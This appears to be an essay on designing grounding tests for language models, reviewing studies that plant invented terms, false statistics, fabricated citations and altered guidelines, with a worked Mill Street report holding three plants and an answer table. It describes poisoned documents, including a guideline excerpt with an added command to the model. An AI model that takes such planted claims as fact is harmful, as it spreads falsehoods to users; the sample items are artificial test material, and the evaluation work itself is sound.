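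Names are harder to invent convincingly. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) built 62,411 nonexistent terms and names by recombining pieces of real ones. For example, they blended "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", then substituted it for "nuclear" in "nuclear chemistry" to get "entermolecule chemistry". For events and other named things, they joined a common pattern to a rarer word, as in "Battle for Wagner". Two people rated samples from 1 to 5. The invented names of events and works scored 2.64 for specificity, compared with 3.62 for rare real ones, so many sounded more like descriptions than names.

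Vague names cause trouble in scoring. When Jung and Gonen asked about a "Delta Air train crash", Mistral 7B replied that it was not widely known and then described a supposed collision involving a Delta shuttle train at Los Angeles airport. It is hard to say whether that is an invention about the planted name or a confused answer about something else. A tester with a few dozen items can avoid much of this by choosing names with no close neighbours. (Some testers generate the whole collection from a database, as in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026).)

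A test can be unrealistic even when the planted detail is worded believably. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of how researchers alter medical test questions, includes a 2025 study in which Omar and colleagues planted false details in clinical prompts. The review classes that test as unlike real use because it involves "intentional misrepresentation". Nearly every planted test does, but some plants resemble real accidents more closely than others, such as a mistyped date or a sentence that mentions a chart an editor has deleted.

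Testers should word the question as carefully as they choose the item. Bang and colleagues wrote ten templates for asking about nonexistent things, from "What can you tell me about" to "Could you provide an overview of". Using several wordings helps with the sensitivity to wording that Sharma and colleagues found. All ten templates presuppose that the thing exists, which can greatly affect the answers. In Jung and Gonen's experiment, Gemini 3.6 Flash treated invented terms as real in 6.3% of its answers when asked whether they existed, and in 41.6% when asked what they meant. Their models had no document to consult, so the rates may not carry over to tests with documents, but a tester should still expect "What does Figure 4 show?" to be a harder test than "Is there a Figure 4?"

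### The Drill-Down and Fabricate Test

Baxi (2025), in *The Drill-Down and Fabricate Test (DDFT)*, a protocol from December 2025, shows what a prepared stock of invented items looks like. Baxi tested models on eight concepts, including natural selection and Newton's second law, and drew the inventions from three pools:

| Pool | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Experts | Professor Eleanor Vance of the Zurich Institute for Theoretical Biology |
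| Claims | "as first formalized in the 1887 Copenhagen Accords" |
| Terms | "the Mercer-Higgins exception", in ethics |

GPT-5.1 wrote the items, and Baxi reviewed each one and searched for it on Google Scholar. A tester should search for the parts of an item as well as the whole. For example, the expert's name, Eleanor Vance, is also the name of the main character in Shirley Jackson's novel *The Haunting of Hill House*, so an answer that contains only the name could be about someone else.

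Depending on the condition, Baxi gives the model a whole reference text about the concept, only the first 75%, 50% or 25% of its characters, or nothing. An interviewer model then asks for the central idea, an example and a checkable detail. In the fourth turn it mentions an invented item as if it were real and asks for a comment, and in the fifth it presses further. Because the invention is in the question, this test is closer to an absent-item question than to a false insertion. It can't show whether a model would repeat the name Professor Vance from a document.

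Baxi acknowledges that nobody calibrated the difficulty of the items, and the examples suggest that it varies widely. If the interviewer attributed Newton's second law to accords of 1887, a model could reject the claim because it knows Newton lived two centuries earlier. It has no similar fact about ethics to rule out a Mercer-Higgins exception, so it can only notice that the name is unfamiliar. One remedy is to try the items on a few models first and record how often they catch each one. Dropping the easy items would make the test more sensitive but also raise the failure rate, so anyone who does this should report it.

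Another weakness is that a model's agreement with the interviewer may reflect politeness. Baxi argues that the first three turns establish the model's knowledge of the subject and that the fifth shows whether it keeps elaborating. These turns help, but Baxi notes that a proper check would vary how firmly the interviewer asserts the invention, or tell the model to put accuracy first.

The rankings are less useful than the pools. In Baxi's results, models that handled the fabrications more accurately in the fourth turn tended to score worse on an overall robustness index (a correlation of −0.817), yet Baxi concluded that rejecting fabrications predicts robustness. The index formula probably contributes to the negative correlation, since it divides by a quantity that rises with one measure of factual accuracy.

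### Checking that the item does not exist

The tester should search for an invented reference's title and authors in at least three places, starting with Crossref, a registry where publishers record their works, then Google Scholar, and then the whole collection of documents the model can search.

Failing to find a cited work doesn't prove that the citation is fabricated. In January 2026, the first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers could not be traced to any work. The corrected version of November 2026 found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%. The original program had damaged many references when reading them from PDF text, then counted the failed lookups as phantoms. İlter's new audit recorded "searched and not found" separately from "could not be checked", but 19 real works were still missing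 from the indexes that the program searched automatically.

To make a fabricated reference safely, a tester should take the same precautions İlter took to catch them. The tester should record each search and its date, repeat any that failed, and look at near matches as well as exact ones. Near matches matter because nine of the 13 fabrications İlter found mixed parts of real publications with invented ones, and two of them had the correct identifier of the paper they distorted. If a planted reference is a mixture like this, a model might recognise the real paper and answer about that, and the scorer won't know how to score the answer.

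It is safer, and also fairly realistic, to invent the authors and title and leave out any identifier. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) examined 100 fabricated citations at the NeurIPS 2025 conference and found that 66% were primarily total fabrications, often with titles that suited the field. The study recommends confirming that authors, title, venue, date and identifier all match the same work, since a reader who checks only some of them can be fooled.

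Invented terms and names need a similar search. Jung and Gonen searched 3.4 billion documents for each one, using four capitalization patterns, and kept only those with no exact match. When they rechecked a sample of 2,260, a model with web search flagged 4.6% as existing, and 6.9% had a variant that appeared in the documents. Removing either group barely changed their results because they had so many items, but in a test with 20 items, a single one that turns out to exist is 5% of the data.

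Searching the collection is as important as searching the web. In a RAG system, a passage from another document might contain a Figure 4 or mention 37.4 per cent. An answer that looks fabricated would then be a retrieval problem, or even correct.

### Placing the item

Models do not read every part of a long input equally well. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) tested models by placing facts at different depths in long inputs. Claude Haiku 4.5's score on questions that needed inference fell to nearly 50% when the facts were in the middle, and recovered when they were near the end. Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed stable as the inputs grew longer. Both models are dated, but a tester can't rule out that position affects newer ones.

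If all the statistics are on the first page and all the citations on the last, the tester can't tell whether the model handles statistics better or just reads first pages better. The simplest precaution is to make separate copies of the document with the item early, in the middle and late. If there are too many items for that, the tester can rotate them so that each position gets a mixture.

The same goes for format. A number in a table or footnote may be harder to use than the same number in a sentence, and it may never reach the model at all. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) points out that some programs extract only the main body of a Word file and drop headers, footnotes and text boxes. A model that never received the planted footnote will appear to have resisted it. Before running the test, the tester should extract the text with the same software as the real system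 and search the output for the planted item. With RAG, the tester must also save the retrieved passages and check that they include the item.

### Making the control version

The control version shows what the model does without the planted detail. If a false statistic appears in 30% of answers about the altered document and never in answers about the control, the insertion caused it. If a similar number also appears in the control answers, the model may be guessing it from general knowledge. When a question asks about an item missing from the document, the tester should also ask the same question about an item that exists, such as Figure 2. A model that refuses both questions is over-refusing, so its correct refusal of the first is weak evidence that it noticed the item was missing.

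The two versions should differ only in the planted item. This is hard because facts in a document depend on each other. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) replaced the names, numbers and dates in 100 Wikipedia excerpts with fictitious ones. They wrote rules to keep each excerpt coherent. If a text reports 14 casualties, of whom 9 were injured and 5 died, any replacements must still add up, and events must stay in the same order. Other rules kept the new values within a sensible range, for example by preventing a person from living to 800. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations and 15 people checked them. Almost half of the question-and-answer pairs needed correction, and the work took about 200 hours, or two hours per document.

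Planting a single item takes much less work, but the tester still has to reread the document to check that everything else still fits. For instance, changing the August bicycle count to 380 would turn a rise into a fall and make the rest of the Mill Street report look odd.

Tighidet and colleagues' results also show why a real document is a poor control for a wholly invented one. All nine models they tested did worse on reasoning questions when the replacements changed the answer, even though the reasoning required was the same. A tester who compared a real report with an invented one would be measuring the effect of unfamiliar content as well as the effect of the planted details.

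### Spare items and storage

Testers should keep some planted items unused. If they rewrite the instructions until a model passes on 20 planted statistics, they need new statistics to tell whether it has improved in general. Published items can also end up in training data. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) recommends private test sets, encrypted test files, regular replacement of items, and keeping questions separate from their solutions.

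Another common precaution is to put a unique string of characters, called a canary string, in every test file so that developers can filter the files out of their training data. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) notes that this works only if developers look for the string and act on it.

People also plant canary strings, and sometimes false facts, to detect data leaks, and these can be confused with the items planted in a grounding test. Anulum's *Counterfactual Canary Facts*, the documentation for a software tool, describes planting a false fact with a secret marker in one customer's data. No legitimate answer should contain the marker, so if it appears, the data has leaked or someone has tampered with the system. *AgentFairBench* (2026) attaches a marker to unpublished test questions, and a model that reproduces it may have been trained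 on material it should not have seen. *ContextLeak* (2025) uses false statements such as "The sun rises in the west" to audit whether private examples in a model's input leak out. Reproducing the planted text signals a problem in all three cases, but in a grounding test it may be exactly what the user asked for, so leak-detection rates don't measure how faithfully a model answers.

Test documents also need safe storage. In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström and colleagues at the University of Gothenburg invented an eye condition called bixonimania and described it in two blog posts and two preprints. At least one of the preprints stated that the entire paper was made up. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, Copilot and Gemini were describing the condition as real by April, and some scientists later cited the preprints.

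Labelling a document as false is therefore not enough. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that models trained on documents with clear signs that the contents were untrue still took up the false claims. The warnings weakened the effect only for egregious falsehoods. A label inside the text would also give the test away to the model, so it belongs on the folder and in the file name. The folder should be out of reach of the public, search engines and colleagues looking for the real report.

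### The Mill Street report with three plants

Here is the Mill Street report with a false statistic, a changed date and a mention of a missing illustration. The bold type marks the changes and would not appear in the test.

> From March to August 2025 the council turned a car lane on Mill Street into a cycle lane. The new lane is 1.8 kilometres long (Figure 1) and follows a design that councillors saw in Copenhagen, the capital of Denmark, where the Tour de France started in **2019**. **Lanes of this design reduce injuries to cyclists by 37.4 per cent (Tarnbeck and Ilvesmoor, 2020).** Automatic counters of the type that Pell and Arkwright (2018) describe recorded an average of 420 bicycles per weekday in February, before the trial, and 630 in August, its last month (Figure 2). At rush hour, drivers took 40 seconds longer to travel the length of the street, close to the delay that Hestrup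 (2021) measured elsewhere. In a council survey of residents that used the questions from Moran and Tisdale (2022), 58 per cent of respondents wanted the lane to stay. A permanent lane would fit the transport plan in Dunmarrow Town Council (2023). Figure 3 shows the crossing at Station Road, **and Figure 4 shows the delay to drivers at each hour of the day**.

The clause about the Tour de France adds a date that a model could know from training, which the original report lacked. Dunmarrow is imaginary, so changing the month when the trial began would test only whether the model can read the document. The race started in Copenhagen in 2022, and the control version gives that year. The changed version gives 2019 rather than 2021, which would be a subtler change, because the Copenhagen start was originally planned for 2021 and a model might remember that.

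All three plants appear together here to save space. In a real test, each would have its own copy and its own control, since a model that notices one problem may become suspicious of everything else. With the instruction "Answer only from the document", the questions and correct responses are as follows:

| Plant | Question | Correct response to the planted version | Correct response to the control version |
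| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False statistic | By how much do lanes of this design reduce injuries to cyclists? | By 37.4 per cent, according to Tarnbeck and Ilvesmoor (2020). | The report contains no injury statistic. |
| Changed date | In which year did the Tour de France start in Copenhagen? | 2019 | 2022 |
| Missing illustration | What delay does Figure 4 show at 8 a.m.? | The report mentions a Figure 4 but does not include it. | The report has no Figure 4. |

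The control for the injury question is also a second test, because any percentage a model gives there is fabricated. For the date, an answer of 2022 to the planted version suggests that the model relied on its training memory rather than the document. A scorer can't just search the answer for "2022", though, because that is also the year of Moran and Tisdale's survey questions.

The illustration is the hardest of the three. The report includes a relevant number, the 40-second delay at rush hour, and a model could easily present it as the 8 a.m. value in Figure 4, which does not exist. The question is fair only if the model can tell which illustrations the document has. If it receives plain text with no pictures or captions, Figures 1 to 3 are missing too, so the tester should supply the page images or at least the three captions.

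If the instruction were "Assess whether the claims are sound", the model should correct the year of the race to 2022 and point out that Figure 4 is missing. For the injury statistic, the model would only need to say that the claim rests on a single paper it could not confirm.

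## Putting false statistics and citations into the source

The simplest planted test gives a model an invented detail and records whether the model repeats it, elaborates on it or flags it as doubtful. A group at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai has run three large experiments of this kind, using made-up diseases in patient cases, false advice in hospital notes and altered treatment guidelines. Other researchers have tested whether models are more likely to accept a false claim when it has a citation or comes from a respectable source.

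### Made-up terms in patient cases

Mahmud Omar and colleagues published the earliest of the Mount Sinai experiments in *Communications Medicine* in August 2025. They wrote fictional patient cases that each contained one made-up disease, symptom, test or other term. According to Mount Sinai's press release, *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, the chatbots reviewed the cases once with no extra guidance and once with a one-line caution that the information might be inaccurate. In a typical failure, a chatbot confidently explained a condition or treatment that does not exist.

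The study used 300 cases in the style of clinical notes and six models, including ChatGPT and DeepSeek-R1. According to eMarketer's *Most GenAI chatbots are vulnerable to hallucinations*, the models failed 50% to 82% of the time, and the caution lowered the average rate from 66% to 44%. (Medical Economics (2025) puts the upper end at 83%, probably because of rounding.)

Eyal Klang, one of the senior researchers, said that the caution cut the errors "nearly in half", but going from 66% to 44% is a drop of only a third. It is also unclear whether the caution helped the models recognise invented terms or made them more likely to flag anything in the case as doubtful. A model that flagged every unfamiliar term would do better on this test but be less useful to a doctor whose patient has a rare disease. Running the same cases with rare but real terms would help separate these explanations.

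The caution also shifts the task from "explain this case" toward "assess this case", so some of the drop may come from clearer instructions.

Much stronger models have since replaced all six, so the rates are mainly of historical interest. The closest result for a 2026 model is probably Jung and Gonen's 41.6% for Gemini 3.6 Flash, but they used different terms, questions and scoring, so the comparison is little evidence about progress.

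Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, used a similar design with five models and 100 questions about orthodontics. Forty-five of the questions named something that does not exist, and they counted any substantive elaboration on it as unsupported. They object that an overall rate gives every unsupported detail the same weight. They also sorted errors by severity, because an invented citation might waste a clinician's time, while an invented treatment protocol could harm a patient. Sorting by severity would be useful outside medicine too. In the Mill Street report, a false injury statistic would be more serious than a wrong year for the Tour de France because only the statistic could affect what the council does with the road.

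### Stress tests and realistic tests

*Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a scoping review of 33 studies, classed 19 of them as unlike real use, including Omar and colleagues' 2025 test. Another 11 used situations that could plausibly arise in clinical work, and three were mixed. For 15 of the 19, the reason was "intentional misrepresentation", meaning a deceptive intent that would not arise between a clinician and a model.

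The reviewers asked whether a practising clinician could plausibly ask a model the question, but did not require the information in it to be correct. Their rules allow false information that could come from a patient's faulty memory, a handover mistake or an incomplete record, as long as the person asking wants clarification. For example, they accepted a study of cancer patients' questions based on false assumptions.

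It is debatable which side of this line a made-up disease falls on. Nobody has a disease that doesn't exist, but a typing error or a misheard word could put one in a medical record. The model receives only a note containing a term that refers to nothing real, and the note would look the same whether a tester planted the term or it got there by accident.

The objection does limit what the rates mean. Suppose that one clinical note in 1,000 contains a nonexistent term, and that a model elaborates on such terms 66% of the time. The model would then fail on 0.66 notes per 1,000, or about one in 1,500. The planted test measures the 66% but not the one in 1,000, which is invented here for illustration.

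The same arithmetic is the main argument for a stress test, since a tester using only ordinary notes would have to check about 1,500 to find one such failure. The Mount Sinai group hopes that hospitals, developers and regulators will use fake terms to test systems before they reach patients. The review calls stress tests essential for finding technical failures and recommends combining them with realistic tests, but it says the current evidence is insufficient to draw conclusions about deployment in clinical systems.

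### False advice in hospital notes

The group's next study, which appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026, used more realistic documents. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes three kinds of material:

- real hospital discharge summaries with one fabricated recommendation added
- common health myths from Reddit
- 300 short clinical scenarios that physicians wrote and validated

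Each case came in several versions, with wording that ranged from neutral to emotional or leading. Malkoç (2026), in *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation*, reports that the study used 3.4 million prompts across 20 models, while the press release mentions nine models and more than a million prompts.

The discharge summaries closely resemble source documents with false insertions, because each is a genuine text with one false addition. One altered summary advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk to soothe their symptoms. Several models accepted this advice without flagging it as unsafe.

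A model that attributes the advice to the note has still reported its source accurately, but telling a patient to drink cold milk is unsafe. False output can also mislead people with medical training. Malkoç cites a randomised experiment in which misleading AI explanations significantly reduced medical students' diagnostic accuracy, while accurate explanations did not significantly improve it.

Overall, the study found that safeguards did not reliably catch false claims written in familiar clinical or social-media language. Dennstädt's news report on the study, *Medical False Statements*, has a headline stating that AI models trust doctors more than social media. Klang also thinks these models are influenced more by how a claim is written than by whether it is correct. This may be right, but comparing discharge notes with Reddit myths cannot establish it, because the claims differ as well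 as the style. A model's training data probably includes many corrections of a common health myth, but none of a recommendation invented for the experiment. A better comparison would put the same false claim in a discharge note and in a Reddit post.

Omar suggests that developers use the study's dataset to check whether the next generation of models passes on fewer false claims. The check will work only while the dataset stays out of the models' training data.

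### Real and altered guidelines

In the group's third experiment, reported in *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues (2026) gave the models a genuine text to compare with the false one. They wrote 500 emergency and hospital cases, each with a clinical question and two excerpts from a treatment guideline, one authentic and one with a single alteration. They asked 21 models to choose the more trustworthy excerpt and explain why, which produced 10,500 decisions. Although the title calls the models agentic, they had no search or other tools.

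The models chose the altered excerpt 40.6% of the time, when guessing at random would have given 50%. The best model, DeepSeek Reasoner, chose it 21.8% of the time and the worst, Mixtral 8x7B, 56%. The rate also depended on the alteration:

| Alteration | Models chose the altered excerpt |
| --- | --- |
| Drug warning removed | 61.7% |
| Allergy information removed | 54.9% |
| Statement of when not to use a treatment removed | 54.9% |
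| Dose changed | 54.2% |
| Wrong group of patients | 49.9% |
| False sign of authority added | 47.4% |
| Recommendation reversed | 44.2% |
| Command to the model added | 43.8% |
| Fabricated citation added | 39.3% |
| Marked as an archived version | 11.9% |

These rates are approximate. The counts behind them add up to 12,002 decisions, more than the models made, and give an average of 46.8% instead of 40.6%. The overall result is more trustworthy because it agrees with the study's other totals.

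The models did best with the archived versions, which they could recognise from a label. They did worst when someone had removed safety information, even though the other excerpt still contained it. A tester who compares the two texts can see the change immediately, but a model has to notice the difference and recognise that it matters for the patient.

The fabricated citations had fake identifiers, some as obvious as "10.9999/fake". GPT-4.1 rejected 92.5% of the excerpts that contained them, but other models rejected far fewer, and some praised the fake citation as "additional evidence". Overall, the models chose these excerpts less than half the time, though the false signs of authority had little effect on their choices.

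The order of the excerpts mattered more than the differences between models. The researchers randomised the order, and the models chose the first excerpt in 72.7% of decisions. GPT-4o-mini did so 95.6% of the time. Across all models, accuracy was 36.7% when the altered excerpt came first and 82.3% when it came second.

These two numbers allow a rough estimate of how often the models noticed the alteration. Suppose a model detects it with probability d, and otherwise chooses the first excerpt with probability b. Then:

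Altered excerpt first: d + (1 − d)(1 − b) = 0.367

Altered excerpt second: d + (1 − d)b = 0.823

Adding the equations gives 1 + d = 1.19, so d is 0.19 and b is about 0.78. On these assumptions, the models detected the alteration in about 19% of decisions and otherwise mostly chose the first excerpt. The calculation ignores differences between models and between alterations, but it fits the reasons the models gave. In 67.2% of the wrong choices, the model described the two excerpts as equivalent.

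If a tester had always put the altered excerpt second, the same models would have appeared 82.3% accurate. Anyone who plants a detail in one of two documents should therefore run the test in both orders. The models tested are not the latest. The three reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 57.4% for the others, so newer systems may well do better.

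### False claims with a citation attached

A planted citation might make a false claim more convincing. To test this, Mao, Kaushik and colleagues built FalseCite, a dataset of about 82,000 false claims (*Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies*, 2026). About 47,000 came from FEVER, a collection of short statements on general subjects, and 35,000 from wrong answers in SciQ, a set of science exam questions.

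Each claim appears in three versions, one with no citation, one with a randomly chosen citation, and one with a citation that suits its subject. One claim is that the Backstreet Boys formed in 1998, and its suitable citation is to experts at PopCulture.com. The citations are phrases such as "According to" followed by the name of a source, not full references.

Mao and colleagues tested three models and had GPT-4.1 decide which responses contained hallucinations.

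| Model | Claim alone | Random citation | Suitable citation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falcon-7B | 62.5% | 77.9% | 70.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.6% | 53.3% | 45.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.0% | 63.6% | 61.0% |

Citations increased the hallucination rate for all three models, most of all for GPT-4o-mini, but random citations had a bigger effect than suitable ones on each model. If the models were responding to authority, citing a music site for a claim about the Backstreet Boys should have had more effect than citing a random source.

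Errors by the judge model, GPT-4.1, may explain some of this. It identified hallucinated responses with 75.2% accuracy on a separate benchmark, and without internet access, it could not check whether a source contained a claim. Mao and colleagues told it to judge the claim itself in these cases, but it still marked some responses as hallucinated because the citation was implausible. Random citations are presumably implausible more often, so the hallucination rate could rise even if the tested model was no more likely to accept the claim. The judge also erred in the other direction, passing a response that attributed a claim about the Golden State Warriors to a nonexistent Wall Street Journal report because the claim itself seemed correct.

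FalseCite therefore provides only weak evidence that a citation makes a model more likely to accept a claim, and the three models it tested are small or outdated. A cleaner test would use two copies of the Mill Street report. Both would include the false statistic that lanes of this design reduce injuries by 37.4 per cent, but only one would credit it to Tarnbeck and Ilvesmoor (2020). The tester would ask the model to assess the report's claims, then count how often it endorsed the statistic. The tester would separately record whether the model repeated or questioned the reference, so that a comment about the citation could not change that count.

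### Numbers from good and bad sources

Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, varied the whole source instead of adding a citation. They invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters, and had GPT-4o write about them in the style of seven sources, including *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, Reddit, fan fiction and rambling documents with no named author. Each document was labeled with its supposed origin. In one example, an invented agency has an annual budget of $11 billion in an encyclopedia article and $9.5 billion in a short story. Since the agency does not exist, a model that gives either number almost certainly took it from the document.

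The test has three tasks. In the first, only an unreliable document answers the question, and the model should decline to answer. In the second, a reliable and an unreliable document give different numbers, and the model should use the reliable one. In the third, the model summarizes both documents and should leave out a fact that appears only in the unreliable one. The prompts tell the model to discard untrustworthy sources, and irrelevant web pages accompany the documents, as they might in a RAG system.

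The table gives the failure rates when the unreliable document had no named source. In the second and third tasks, the reliable document was written in the style of *Britannica*.

| Model | Unreliable document only | Conflicting numbers | Summary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.2% | 32.5% | 40.2% |
| GPT-4o | 99.3% | 11.2% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 2.7% | 8.0% |
| o4-mini | 99.7% | 2.7% | 26.8% |
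| o3 | 100.0% | 1.8% | 42.2% |

OpenAI's o3 failed every time when the unreliable document had the only answer, but almost never when an encyclopedia article gave a different one. Most of the other models showed a similar contrast. The models seem to use a better source when they have one, and otherwise whatever is available. This matters for questions about a single document, because a planted statistic in the Mill Street report has no competing number elsewhere in the text.

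Apparent authority affected the summaries. When the unreliable document was in the style of Reddit, its fact appeared in 60.2% of GPT-4o's summaries, compared with 20.5% when the document had no named source. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rates were 57.3% and 8.0%. Ahdritz and Kleiman changed the writing style and the label together, so it is unclear which made the difference. They also class Reddit as potentially trustworthy, so using a fact from it is a less serious failure.

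When Ahdritz and Kleiman asked the models separately which sources were better, the models answered correctly, but they often did not act on this judgement. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning for one summary included the point that fan fiction is not a factual source, yet the summary mentioned a "Climate Resilience Grant Program" that appeared only in the fan fiction. To find out whether a model will resist a bad source, a tester therefore has to give it one and check the answer, rather than only ask the model to rate the source.

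Ahdritz and Kleiman also used 413 pairs of real news articles, with one from Reuters and one from an unreliable source in each pair. They inserted a harmless detail into both articles, such as the colour of somebody's shirt, and made the two versions disagree. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on 24.0% of a sample of 150 pairs. But the scoring counted "I don't know" as a hallucination, and the model gave that answer about 22% of the time, so it rarely gave the wrong detail. In one of its "I don't know" answers, it identified the Reuters article as more trustworthy.

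The scoring is strict in the first task too. A model that answered "a fan-fiction story gives the budget as $9.5 billion" would fail because it had not declined to answer, even though a reader would know not to rely on the number. A tester should record such answers separately from those that state the number as fact. The models tested are all outdated, so the contrast between the tasks is more useful than the exact rates.

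### Bixonimania

A planted claim may turn up in chatbot answers if it is public. Osmanovic Thunström and colleagues wrote fake papers about bixonimania, an eye condition they invented and attributed to computer screens. They did not give the papers to the chatbots themselves, but according to Smithsonian Magazine, someone who told ChatGPT about sore, itchy eyes and pink eyelids might have received bixonimania as a possible explanation.

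The papers were not subtle. Futurism reports that they referred to *Star Trek*, *The Simpsons* and *The Lord of the Rings*, yet Perplexity treated the condition as real, as Copilot and Gemini did. ChatGPT was inconsistent. In 2026 it told the journal *Nature* that bixonimania was "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label", but it later gave a different answer. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, also lists ChatGPT among the chatbots that spread the claim. (The entry marks its own summary as AI-generated, so it is weak evidence on the details.)

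These reports are good evidence that a false claim in a public document can end up in a chatbot's answers even when the question doesn't mention it. They don't show how often this happens, because they describe individual answers rather than counting failures on a fixed set of questions. There was also no control, such as a similar description of a real but obscure eye condition.

If a chatbot found a bixonimania preprint through a web search, its answer may have been grounded in that document, and the failure was in trusting a bad source. If it had learned about bixonimania in training, it may have had no source document at all. A tester could tell these cases apart by saving the pages the chatbot retrieved and asking the same question with search turned off.

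A tester can do this in a private RAG collection without putting false medical claims on the public web. The tester can add a fake paper to a set of real ones, describe the symptoms without naming the condition, and check whether the system retrieves the paper and whether the diagnosis appears in the answer. As a control, the tester can ask the same question with the fake paper removed.

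## Changing a true detail to see whether the model reads the page

In a changed-fact test, the model is told to answer only from the document, so the correct answer is the one the document gives, even though it is false. If the Mill Street report has been altered to date the Tour de France's Copenhagen start to 2019, a model that answers 2022, the true year, fails the test because it has relied on its training memory.

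Tests on an unaltered document can miss this failure. WillowTree, a commercial software firm, reports surprisingly high accuracy scores in early tests of a RAG system for a large financial institution. When the developers inspected the retrieved passages, they found that one of the model's correct answers was not in them. The model had supplied it from training.

### The procedure

The test has five steps:

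1. Pick a fact that the model probably knows.
2. Ask for it several times without the document, and drop the question if the model doesn't reliably get it right.
3. Replace the fact in the document with another of the same type, such as a year with a year.
4. Change anything else in the document that depends on it.
5. Ask the question again with the altered document, and separately with the original.

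*Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) follows much the same outline, using facts such as the location of a well-known landmark.

Skipping the second step makes the results hard to interpret, because a model that never knew the fact has no correct memory to override. Jeripity Venkata used 450 questions whether or not the models knew the answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got only 52% of them right without a document. Its 99.1% rate of following a contradicting sentence therefore includes many questions it couldn't answer from memory. Whether the model knew the answer can make a large difference. In a version of the test that reminded the model of its earlier answer, Llama 4 Maverick followed the page on 83.0% of the questions it had originally got wrong and 56.6% of those it had got right.

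Checking what the models know rules out many questions. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) started with 150 exam questions in psychology, economics and health. They kept only the 86 that suited the test and that all five of their models answered correctly at least 80% of the time.

For the third step, *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021) set the pattern for many later tests. It sorts answers into people, dates, numbers, organisations and locations, and replaces every mention of the answer in the passage. A substitute of the same type can still be unbelievable, though. One of Jeripity Venkata's random substitutes made an Assyrian king from about 1800 BC the father of the American politician Rand Paul. Another credited *Breaking Bad*, which first aired in 2008, to a director who had died decades earlier. A model may reject these only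 because the dates are impossible.

### Counting the answers

Each answer follows the page, follows memory or does neither. The third group includes refusals, misreadings and unrelated errors. If P, M and O are the numbers of answers in each group and N is the total, the three shares are P/N, M/N and O/N. Here is an invented count for two models that each answered 200 questions:

| | Model A | Model B |
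| --- | --- | --- |
| Follows the page | 160 (80%) | 100 (50%) |
| Follows memory | 24 (12%) | 15 (7.5%) |
| Neither | 16 (8%) | 85 (42.5%) |
| M/(M + P) | 13% | 13% |

The last row is the memorization ratio, a common measure in this literature. It leaves out the answers in the third group, so the two models look identical although Model B follows the page far less often. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out that a low ratio may also only mean that the model never learned the original answer. The ratio also depends on how much evidence the model receives. In *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022), it fell as the researchers supplied more passages.

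Reporting all three shares keeps a tester from blaming memory for every wrong answer. When Tighidet and colleagues replaced the names and numbers in Wikipedia excerpts, Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 95.67% to 92.30%. But only 2.0% of its wrong answers to reasoning questions matched the original fact, and across nine models that share ranged from 1.0% to 3.2%. Almost all the errors belonged in the third group, matching neither the page nor the original fact. Replacing all the names and numbers left few familiar names to prompt the original answer, so the memory share could well be higher when only one detail changes.

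The instruction can matter more than anything else in the test. Jeripity Venkata gave five models the same 100 false sentences under two instructions. Told to use only the document, the models followed it essentially every time. Told to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 followed it 6.1% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 7.6% and DeepSeek V3 70.8%. (The first result probably leaves out answers that gave neither name, since a breakdown by how well known the fact was puts the rates only at 91% or above.)

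A one-sentence document is about as easy to follow as a document can be. *Task Matters* (2025) also told models to ignore their own beliefs and rely on the passage, and every model still did worse when the passage contradicted those beliefs. A near-perfect score on single sentences is therefore weak evidence that a model will follow a long report.

### FaithEval

*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known benchmark of this kind. It has three types of context, but only the counterfactual type is strictly a changed-fact test.

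| Context | How the researchers made it | Correct answer | Questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counterfactual | A model wrote several paragraphs of invented evidence for a wrong answer to a school science question | The wrong answer | About 1,000 |
| Inconsistent | They joined a passage to an altered copy that supports a different answer | "Conflict" | About 1,500 |
| Unanswerable | A model rewrote a passage to remove the evidence for the answer | "Unknown" | About 2,400 |

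In one counterfactual example, the question is why a tree branch floats on water, and the passage supports the answer that wood is magnetic. GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the science questions correctly without a passage. With the counterfactual passages, it gave the answer the passage supported only 47.5% of the time, compared with 95% for people on a sample. The other 52.5% includes any other wrong options the model chose as well as answers from memory, so it doesn't measure how often the model relied on memory.

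On the inconsistent contexts, the GPT-4 models averaged 89.35% and Microsoft's small Phi-3 models 5.8%. Phi-3-medium scored 75.8% on the original versions of the unanswerable passages but replied "unknown" to only 7.4% of the altered ones.

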